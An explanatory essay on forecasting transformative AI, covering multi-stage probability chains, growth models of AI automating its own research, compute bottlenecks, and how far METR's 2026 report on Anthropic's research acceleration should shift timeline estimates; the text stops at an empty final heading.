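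### Were the later steps conditional on the earlier ones?

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected a *multiple-stage fallacy* in the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. This is Yudkowsky's name for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them, and trusting the small number that results. This method makes almost anything look improbable, including things that then happen.

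Another commenter looked for steps whose probabilities had not been adjusted for the earlier steps. The clearest case was the economic depression. The essay puts the historical chance of a severe depression at about 10% in 20 years, and it uses essentially the same rate, 0.5% a year, for a world on track for transformative AGI. But in that world AI is already doing a large share of people's work well before 2043, and the commenter thought this would make a depression much less likely. It could also make one more likely, since an investment boom in AI might end in a crash. Either way, it would be surprising if such a large change in the economy did not change the risk.

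This mistake has little effect on the total. The 95% in the table implies that about half of all severe depressions would derail transformative AGI. The commenter would have said one in ten, because growth in scientific papers, patents and the size of AI models had not visibly slowed after past financial crises. But removing the step raises the total only from 0.40% to 0.42%, and removing all five kinds of derailment raises it to 1.1%.

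The same criticism matters more for chips and electricity. Cheap AGI and good robots should make it easier to build factories and power stations, and raising the probability of this step from 46% to 90% would nearly double the total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that AGI can't help build the factories needed to create it. They thought training an early AGI might take between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 operations, so only its weaker predecessors could help with the construction. The commenter answered that those predecessors would be very capable by 2030 or 2035 and would have years to help. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but expected them to speed up the work only about as much as better computer tools always have. The section "What do models of AI improving AI say about the chance?" discusses how far AI can accelerate AI research.

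Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that all the steps were necessary. He thought AI learned much more slowly than people and would probably transform the world long before it learned as fast. Many copies of a system can also learn in parallel. This was already the dominant practice in 2023, but the essay seemed to give it less than a 10% chance of being the solution to slow learning. Dropping the step about learning speed raises the total to 1%.

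Christiano also asked what the 60% for algorithms referred to. He suspected that even the methods of 2013 might produce AGI with enough computing power, and another commenter gave the methods of 2023 about an 80% chance if computing power were practically unlimited. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained that they meant algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. This answers the question, but it makes cost part of the algorithms step when cost also has a step of its own, so a forecaster can easily count the same difficulty twice.

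The cost step lowers the total more than any other. In the essay, this step requires at least a 100,000-fold improvement from hardware and software combined. The essay's hypothetical future chip is 100 times as cost-effective as the H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The commenter who raised the depression figure noted that existing price trends would produce roughly such a chip within two decades, even without help from advanced AI. Raising the probability of this step alone from 16% to 50% would bring the total to 1.2%.

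### The early steps since 2023

Even people who think the best current systems are AGI may doubt that the first step has happened, because the essay requires AI that can learn nearly any human task, and many definitions of AGI require less. The essay treats AI's growing role in AI research as an aid to progress that does not by itself complete any of the ten steps.

The table shows how the total probability would rise if steps succeeded. If suitable algorithms existed today and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%. If AI could also learn faster than people, the total would be 1.7%, and if AI also cost less than $25 an hour to run, the total would be 10%.

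These figures are still too low for someone who thinks those steps are complete, because the other probabilities should rise too. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of enough robots and chips by 2043, they had to allow for the algorithms not arriving until 2042. If the algorithms existed in 2026, industry would have 17 years to build the rest. For the same reason, if an early step is late, a forecaster should lower the later probabilities.

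### Missing routes

Several of Nielsen's readers complained that he had left out steps, such as the world avoiding an asteroid impact or a solar flare that destroys its computers. Nielsen answered that he had already counted such dangers, since anything that could prevent A lowers P(A). A chain can leave out a step without error if the forecaster accounts for the obstacle when estimating the remaining steps.

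Leaving out a route is different, because no factor in the chain accounts for it. In the 100 futures above, 25 contained human-level AI that did not rapidly improve itself. That AI might still transform the world, since people could copy software workers in moments. If it does so in 40% of those 25 futures, the law of total probability adds these 10 futures to the 15 from the chain, making the probability of a transformed world 25%.

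Whether the extra ten futures count depends on how the event is defined. Nielsen later explained that by C he meant machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth, which excludes those ten futures. If a singularity means rapid, AI-driven transformation, they count, and Nielsen's chain gives too low a probability.

The ten-step essay has a similar problem with war. It includes a step for wars that derail transformative AGI, but a war might also hasten it, for instance if governments poured money into AI to win. When a commenter raised this, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war began by 2030. The earlier steps could include this effect, but a forecaster who gives every possible setback its own step, and does not do the same for possible boosts,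 will probably underestimate the overall probability.

Listing the routes to an event can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If ten independent routes are each given a cautious-looking 5%, the event comes out as about 40% likely. If most of those routes should have been given 0.5%, the correct figure would be nearer 5%.

### When a chain is worth using

One commenter on the forum defended multiplying the probabilities of stages, saying that businesses routinely do it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works better than guessing the final figure. The commenter also thought it premature to speak of a fallacy, because Yudkowsky had relied on only two examples. One was the statistician Nate Silver's six-stage argument that Donald Trump would not win the 2016 Republican nomination, which proved wrong. The other was the commenter's own estimate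 for cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival), which nobody can check yet.

A business can count how many visitors complete each stage, so its chain contains real information about the parts. A forecaster of AGI has records of that kind for chip factories and depressions, but not for machines that redesign themselves. That suggests the following rules:

- Define the final event first, and then try to imagine it happening although one of the steps has failed. If that is easy, the step is not necessary, and the chain needs a second route.
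- Split a step only where there is separate evidence about the parts. Otherwise the split adds another guess.
- Estimate each step for a world in which the earlier ones have succeeded, and consider when they succeeded. If the answer is the same as for today's world, find out why.
- Multiply neighbouring steps back together and ask whether the combined claim is believable, as Nielsen did with the machines that nobody would switch on.
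- Estimate the failures too. The probabilities of all the ways in which the event happens and all the ways in which it doesn't must add up to 100%.
- Estimate the whole event directly as well, and explain any large gap. Davidson's prior gave AGI about 8% by 2036, seven years before the deadline in the ten-step essay. To move from 8% to 0.4%, a forecaster needs evidence at least 20 times as likely if transformative AGI will miss the deadline as if it will meet it. Detailed knowledge of chips, robots and costs might be that strong, but the number of steps in the chain is not evidence at all.

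## What do models of AI improving AI say about the chance?

In one step of Nielsen's chain, human-level machines rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence. He thought a reasonable person could give this step any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Economists have an equation for a similar process, in which discoveries affect the pace of later discoveries, and several recent papers apply it to AI systems that do AI research. These papers reduce the broad question to the value of one number, which researchers can try to estimate from past data.

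### The growth equation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of the equation. Chan and Winter's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper focuses on software (the algorithms, data and code behind AI systems) because a company can deploy better software almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

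Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly effort speeds progress. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of quality halves the growth rate unless effort rises to compensate.

For the growth rate to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Quality then doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles, and this ratio is called r. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every three years and software quality doubles every two, r is 1.5.

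While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, effort depends on the quality of the software. If better software halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. If it makes each researcher more capable instead, Chan and colleagues assume that effort rises in the same proportion, though they call this questionable. Either way E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

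growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is another constant. If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, an estimate that Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

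They also calculate how fast progress would accelerate if λ were 1.40 and β were 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of AI training about that often. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. All nine would take 17 months, counted from when AI takes over all the research.

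Here r always means the ratio λ/β. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent on A in the equation for how fast A rises, which is 1 + λ − β. The ratio is above 1 exactly when Ord's exponent is, and the two are nearly equal when β is close to 1. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the ratio is 1.386 and Ord's exponent is 1.39. But if λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, the ratio would be 2 and Ord's exponent only 1.3.

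### How uncertainty about r becomes a probability

Nobody knows r exactly, so a forecaster needs a probability distribution for it. Suppose the median is 1.2, with a 90% chance that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6. These limits are a factor of 3 below and above the median, which suits a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of r follows a bell curve.

The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182. In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so one standard deviation is ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.668. The threshold, r = 1, has a logarithm of zero, which is 0.182/0.668, or 0.27, standard deviations below the middle. About 61% of the curve lies above that point, so the forecaster gives a 61% chance that r exceeds 1.

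With the same median and a narrower range of 0.8 to 1.8, the chance would be 77%. A wider range moves the chance closer to 50%, so a figure like 61% may reflect ignorance more than evidence for acceleration.

The main published estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI. Its central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% ranges. The figures of 1.40 and 1.01 are averages across the three subfields. For each range, the table gives the chance that r exceeds 1, calculated by fitting first a lognormal curve and then a normal curve to the range's two limits.

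| 90% range for r | Chance that r exceeds 1, lognormal | Chance that r exceeds 1, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 to 2.09 | 74% | 84% |
| 0.38 to 2.71 | 51% | 78% |
| 1.07 to 3.21 | 97% | 96% |

For the widest range, the estimated probability varies from 51% to 78% depending only on the choice of curve. The estimates favour acceleration, but they don't settle the question even if the data behind them are sound.

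### What the estimates rest on

Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. They measure research effort by counting the people who have published papers in a field. If the count leaves out a neighbouring field that contributed ideas and grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some inventions bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one example. An estimate that credits researchers with gains that depended on bigger computers will be too high. The error will be largest in the case that matters here, where AI labour multiplies while the stock of chips hardly grows.

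The average λ of 1.40 may be a symptom of this. The equation comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall just below the threshold. This is a reason to trust the estimate of r less, but it doesn't refute it, since a different λ would also change the β that best fits the data.

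Other omissions probably make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a system to use tools. The model also treats researchers as if enough mediocre ones could replace a genius. If they can't, a gain in capability adds more to research effort than the equation allows. Economists have tested equations like this one against growth of a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be much faster.

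### Why r = 1 is not the dividing line for a singularity

An r below 1 means that progress slows down after full automation, but it may start from a very high speed. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, and automation multiplies research effort by 100 on the first day. Progress immediately becomes about 40 times as fast. If software quality was doubling every 4.5 months beforehand, it would improve 100-million-fold in about two and a half years before progress slowed to its pre-automation pace. Limits on computing power, or on how good software can get, would probably end the burst much sooner. Even so, being sure that r is 0.8 isn't enough to rule out a singularity.

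An r above 1 doesn't guarantee one either, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. With the central estimates, software quality has to improve about 360-fold before progress becomes ten times as fast. If quality could double only three times, progress would become slightly more than twice as fast and then fade. Ord lists several limits that AI might reach well before any limit on intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may be far worse than the best possible machine, and some skills may depend on training data that nobody has collected.

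### Adding chips and money

Feedback beyond software could also contribute to an explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors at once, where discoveries in one make research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

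In a simplified case, AI does all the research on both software and chips, and its total effort is the quality of the software multiplied by the quality of the chips. Each doubling of effort brings 0.8 doublings of software quality and 0.3 doublings of chip quality. Neither field could sustain an explosion alone, but together they raise effort by 1.1 doublings, which is enough for progress to keep accelerating.

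Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and it starts from full automation of software research, which is one of the main things in dispute.

Tasks that AI can't do might limit how much it can speed up research. If people still do 10% of the work and can't do it any faster, research can't become more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. At 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, because the limit keeps rising. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much they would slow progress.

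This literature comes from a small group of researchers. Davidson, who devised the semi-informative priors, and the economist Anton Korinek worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Ord's argument about the length of each round

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small discovery immediately made the AI researchers slightly better. But a company has to develop, train and deploy a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

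If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is also finite, however large the improvements become. Reaching infinity by some date would require infinitely many rounds in a finite period, as in Yudkowsky's example, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also get shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many of them would not fit in a finite period.

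Under Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to an unlimited total. If the rounds shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, even when each round multiplies quality by an enormous and growing factor. The gains can get smaller each round and still produce a singularity, provided that the rounds shorten fast enough and the gains add up without limit.

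Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical, as when monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on. In the standard equation, all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity, so someone who relied on it would mistake those three months for the approach to a singularity. Ord thinks fast growth without a vertical asymptote is the normal case once models include the length of each round.

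Ord considers it very unlikely that developers can shorten the rounds indefinitely. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but these are only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better training methods take months to have an effect, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. He therefore expects progress in an explosion to start at the steady rate that human researchers can manage, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, settle at a much faster steady rate, and level off when AI reaches some ceiling.

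His argument defeats the mathematical singularity but is much weaker against an AI singularity, which only requires the world to change within a few years. If each round doubles software quality, a year brings a 16-fold improvement with three-month rounds and a 4,096-fold improvement with one-month rounds. The forecast therefore depends on how short the rounds can get, and Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report this. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient methods would shorten training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

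A measure of AI ability can also become infinite after a limited improvement. For example, if an AI system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between mistakes on those tasks becomes infinite. Its success rate on them has only risen to 100%, and it may still be poor at everything else.

### When the date is random

The 17-month calculation gives one date for each value of r. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies software quality by some factor and changes the rate at which later ones tend to arrive. Quality still reaches infinity if and only if r is above 1, so chance affects only the date.

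With the figures Chan and colleagues used, smooth growth would reach infinity after 16.65 months. Li and colleagues stress that this number and their others are illustrations and "not empirical forecasts of AI development". The table shows what happens when progress comes in steps of different sizes.

| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Average date, in months | 90% range, in months | Chance within 12 months |
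|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

The date of a singularity is almost fixed if progress consists of many small steps, because luck averages out over them. If progress depends on a few breakthroughs, the average date is later, but a very early date is also more likely. Nobody has measured the size of a typical step, which depends partly on what counts as one idea.

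As the singularity gets closer, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in days but not as a proportion of the time remaining. This is because each improvement speeds up everything that follows by the same factor, so the rest of the process is always a faster copy of the whole. Suppose each improvement doubles quality, and let one unit of time be the expected wait for the next doubling. At every stage, the remaining time averages 4.2 units, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 units. When the next doubling is a month away on average, the singularity may be anywhere from about two to seven months away.

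This regularity implies that a response taking a year must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late to have that chance.

Acceleration could also be hard to recognise. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement arrive, knows the starting rate, and must tell steady from accelerating progress with at most a 5% chance of error. If each improvement is 1%, the observer can decide after about 6.6 months, when ten months remain on average. If each improvement doubles quality, the observer needs about 17 months, and fewer than two remain. Real observers would need longer if they saw only product releases and test scores.

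All these results assume that r is known. Uncertainty about r matters more, because the waiting time becomes extremely long when r is just above 1. For smooth growth, the waiting time is 1/(0.154 × (λ − β)) months, where 0.154 is the starting growth rate per month. This is 16.65 months if the gap between λ and β is 0.39, nearly 14 years if it is 0.039, and about 139 years if it is 0.0039.

Li and colleagues apply this to the first range in the earlier table, 0.73 to 2.09, with a lognormal curve. The chance that r exceeds 1 is 74%. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. For long waits, doubling the wait halves the chance of exceeding it, so the average wait is infinite even though the event is certain whenever r exceeds 1.

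The 74% is therefore too high for a forecast with a deadline. On these assumptions, the chance of an explosion within five years of full automation is 0.743 × 0.85, or 63%.

Li and colleagues also confirm Ord's point. If each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce, quality never becomes infinite, whatever r is. With a three-month delay and the same λ and β, the logarithm of quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so quality still grows faster than any exponential.

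### The computing-power bottleneck

Researchers test most ideas by running experiments, and experiments need computing power. If a million AI researchers share the chips that a thousand people used before, they may spend most of their time waiting. This limit is the most important objection to the simple form of the growth equation, which has no separate term for experiments.

Davidson sets out the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs. Let L be research labour and C be computing power, both measured relative to today's levels. Giving the two inputs equal weight,

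pace of progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and if C stays at 1 the pace can't rise above (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 that is 2^5, or 32, which agrees with Davidson's figure of about 30. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

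| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up with today's chips |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

A modest change in ρ, which describes how far labour and experiments depend on each other in AI research, can turn a minor speed-up into an enormous one. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying that there is "no good estimate" of this dependence.

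At thirty times today's pace, ten years of progress would take four months, but that pace wouldn't last if ideas kept getting harder to find and extra labour no longer helped. With β at 1.01 and a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow to today's pace after about six months. Software would by then be about 29 times as good, an improvement that would otherwise have taken about 22 months. That would probably fall well short of a singularity unless AI was already close to transforming the world.

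Supporters of a software explosion reply that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by large factors over the years without either one halting progress, which suggests that ρ is closer to zero than −0.2. They add that more labour can get more out of the same chips, because careful researchers design more informative experiments and catch faults before running them. Researchers may also find approaches that need fewer experiments.

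The historical reply is weaker if the scarce resource is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have many more chips than before, but the biggest runs have also grown, so the number of these large experiments a company can run may hardly have changed. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data as ruling out a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves, because developers can use the savings to make their largest runs bigger.

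Developers can already predict the results of some large training runs from small ones, and AI systems doing research might learn to do it better. The bottleneck would be less severe if small experiments reliably showed what works at full scale, but it would remain if important discoveries appeared only at full scale. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and ask companies to report how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

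Training data could be a bottleneck too. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems now learn largely from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research has some of this advantage, since an AI system can make a change and measure whether training improves. Biology may lack it, because many of its answers come from slow, expensive experiments on living things. An explosion could therefore produce superhuman programmers and mathematicians well before it changed medicine or manufacturing.

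### From r to the chance of a singularity

The probability that r exceeds 1 is only one input to the probability that a singularity happens by a given date. The law of total probability shows how much it contributes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI companies fully automate AI research early enough for it to matter, and a 61% chance that r exceeds 1. After full automation, they give a singularity by the deadline a 60% chance if r is above 1, which allows for bottlenecks, and a 20% chance if it isn't, which allows for a large initial burst. Without full automation, they give it a 5% chance.

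After full automation, the chance is 0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.444, or about 44%. Overall, it is 0.60 × 0.444 + 0.40 × 0.05, or about 29%.

This forecaster's estimate would rise from 29% to 38% if they were certain that r was above 1, and fall to 14% if they were certain it was not. Learning whether companies will fully automate AI research in time would change the estimate more, to 44% if they will and 5% if they will not.

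## How far should new evidence move the estimate?

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave forecasters new evidence on how soon AI companies might automate their own research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Some forecasters brought their dates forward by about a year, while others moved theirs much less. In Bayesian terms, they disagreed about the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable such a report is if full automation is close than if it is far off.

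### What METR measured

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free access to its models.

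The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since.

| Basis | Recent pace, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
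| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The first row means that one year brought nearly two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Its 95% interval covers only the noise within one analysis, and the second row shows how much the result depends on the choice of analysis. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

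METR also had scores for models that Anthropic has not released, and these make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could draw that conclusion, with the jump coming at the model called Mythos.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to messier work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training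 a model, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts as missing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are missing too. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the full version.

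For an outsider, then, much of the evidence is that METR's staff reached this judgement. They had no obvious wish to reach it, and Mowshowitz recalls that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Turning a report into a likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. She thinks a sound investigation in autumn 2026 would have a 50% chance of finding that the pace of research had doubled if full automation is that close, and a 5% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10. If the investigation finds the doubling, her prior odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%.

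She then considers how the report might be wrong. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that the method is faulty, and thinks a faulty method would find a doubling 70% of the time whatever the truth. The probability of the finding is now

- 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54 if full automation is close
- 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.18 if it is not

The ratio drops from 10 to 3, and her posterior is about 43%. A fairly small doubt about the method has removed most of the report's weight as evidence because, if automation is far off, a faulty method is much more likely than a sound one to produce the finding. The finding should also raise her probability that the method is faulty, from 20% to 56% on these numbers.

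| Prior | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

Two people who agree that the ratio is 3 may therefore still end up at 14% and 75%.

The ratio should also cover only what is new, and Anthropic had already published relevant figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a doubling, and that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for its model Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

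If the forecaster had already applied a ratio of 5 to those figures, she would have been at 56% before METR published. A further ratio of only 2 would then bring her to 71%. Applying the full 10 on top of the 5 would count the same evidence twice and bring her to 93%.

Mowshowitz changed his estimate only slightly because he had already taken account of what people inside the companies were saying. He argues that anyone who changed theirs a lot must have been mistaken before. That is too strong, because the forecaster who started at 20% gave the finding a 14% chance if the method was sound, and events with a 14% chance do happen. His criticism is fair when applied to someone who had ignored evidence that was already public.

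### Filtering simulated histories

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group has since built the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible histories. For each one, it draws a value for every unknown quantity from a probability distribution and calculates what would follow. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of simulated histories in which it does.

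A forecaster can update such a model without an explicit likelihood ratio by discarding every history that conflicts with the new evidence and counting again. Suppose that full automation arrives by the end of 2027 in 200 of 1,000 histories, and that a large speed-up occurs in November 2026 in 30 of those 200 and in 8 of the other 800. If that speed-up is observed, 38 histories remain. Full automation arrives by the deadline in 30 of them, so the estimate rises from 20% to 79%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The speed-up has a probability of 15% in the first group and 1% in the second, so the likelihood ratio is 15, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 15 to 4.

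In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) applied such a filter to the real model. They estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8. That was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs.

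The forecast milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers. Among the histories that matched the 1.7, the median date for SAR was February 2027.

They then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the dates later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but in most histories that met the first condition, the speedup had risen even faster from a lower starting point, and the second condition removed many of those histories.

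The group also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7 times in November | Median February 2027 |
| Filtered model, also 1.2 times in May | Later |
| Straight-line trend in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
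| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

In the fourth row, the December estimate assumes that staff reports of their own speed-up are accurate, and the July estimate assumes that the whole speed-up came within the last 12 months. The research-taste trend gives later dates than the filtered model partly because it leaves out any further acceleration from automation. Most of the methods extend trends at Anthropic, and several use the company's own figures, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

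Another weakness of the filter is that it treats 1.7 as known. If METR's overall figure were really 1.3 and AI's share were still 80%, the part due to AI would be about 1.2. If the overall figure were 3, AI's part would be about 2.4. The lower figure would hardly be surprising, since according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

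A more careful method keeps every history and weights each one by the chance that METR would have reported what it did if that history were true. In the example with 1,000 histories, suppose each history that the earlier method discarded now gets one twentieth of the weight of a matching one. The chance of full automation by the end of 2027 then falls from 79% to 45%, because the earlier method discarded so many histories.

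### When the evidence surprises the model

If something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, it might be a rare result from a good model, or the model might be wrong. Filtering allows only for the first possibility, because every history it keeps comes from the same model.

Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model's basic design before November, and would have given so large a speed-up a 4% chance if the design was right and a 30% chance if it was wrong. The probability of the speed-up occurring with a correct design was then 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032, and with a wrong one 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060. After seeing the speed-up, she should lower her confidence in the design to 0.032/(0.032 + 0.060), or 35%. She should then give the filtered date of February 2027 about a third of the weight in her forecast, and give the rest to what she would believe without the model.

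The surviving histories also have implications about the present that people can check. In the median history, AI already matched a median human researcher's research taste in September 2026. METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training doesn't contradict this, since a median researcher might not be able to either. But if people who work with these systems think AI's judgement is clearly worse than a median researcher's, the filter has kept the wrong histories.

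Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's parameters and structure to explain why it had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. Using judgement as well as the model, they forecast overall that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and that there is a 35% to 65% chance of *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which they define as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

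### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

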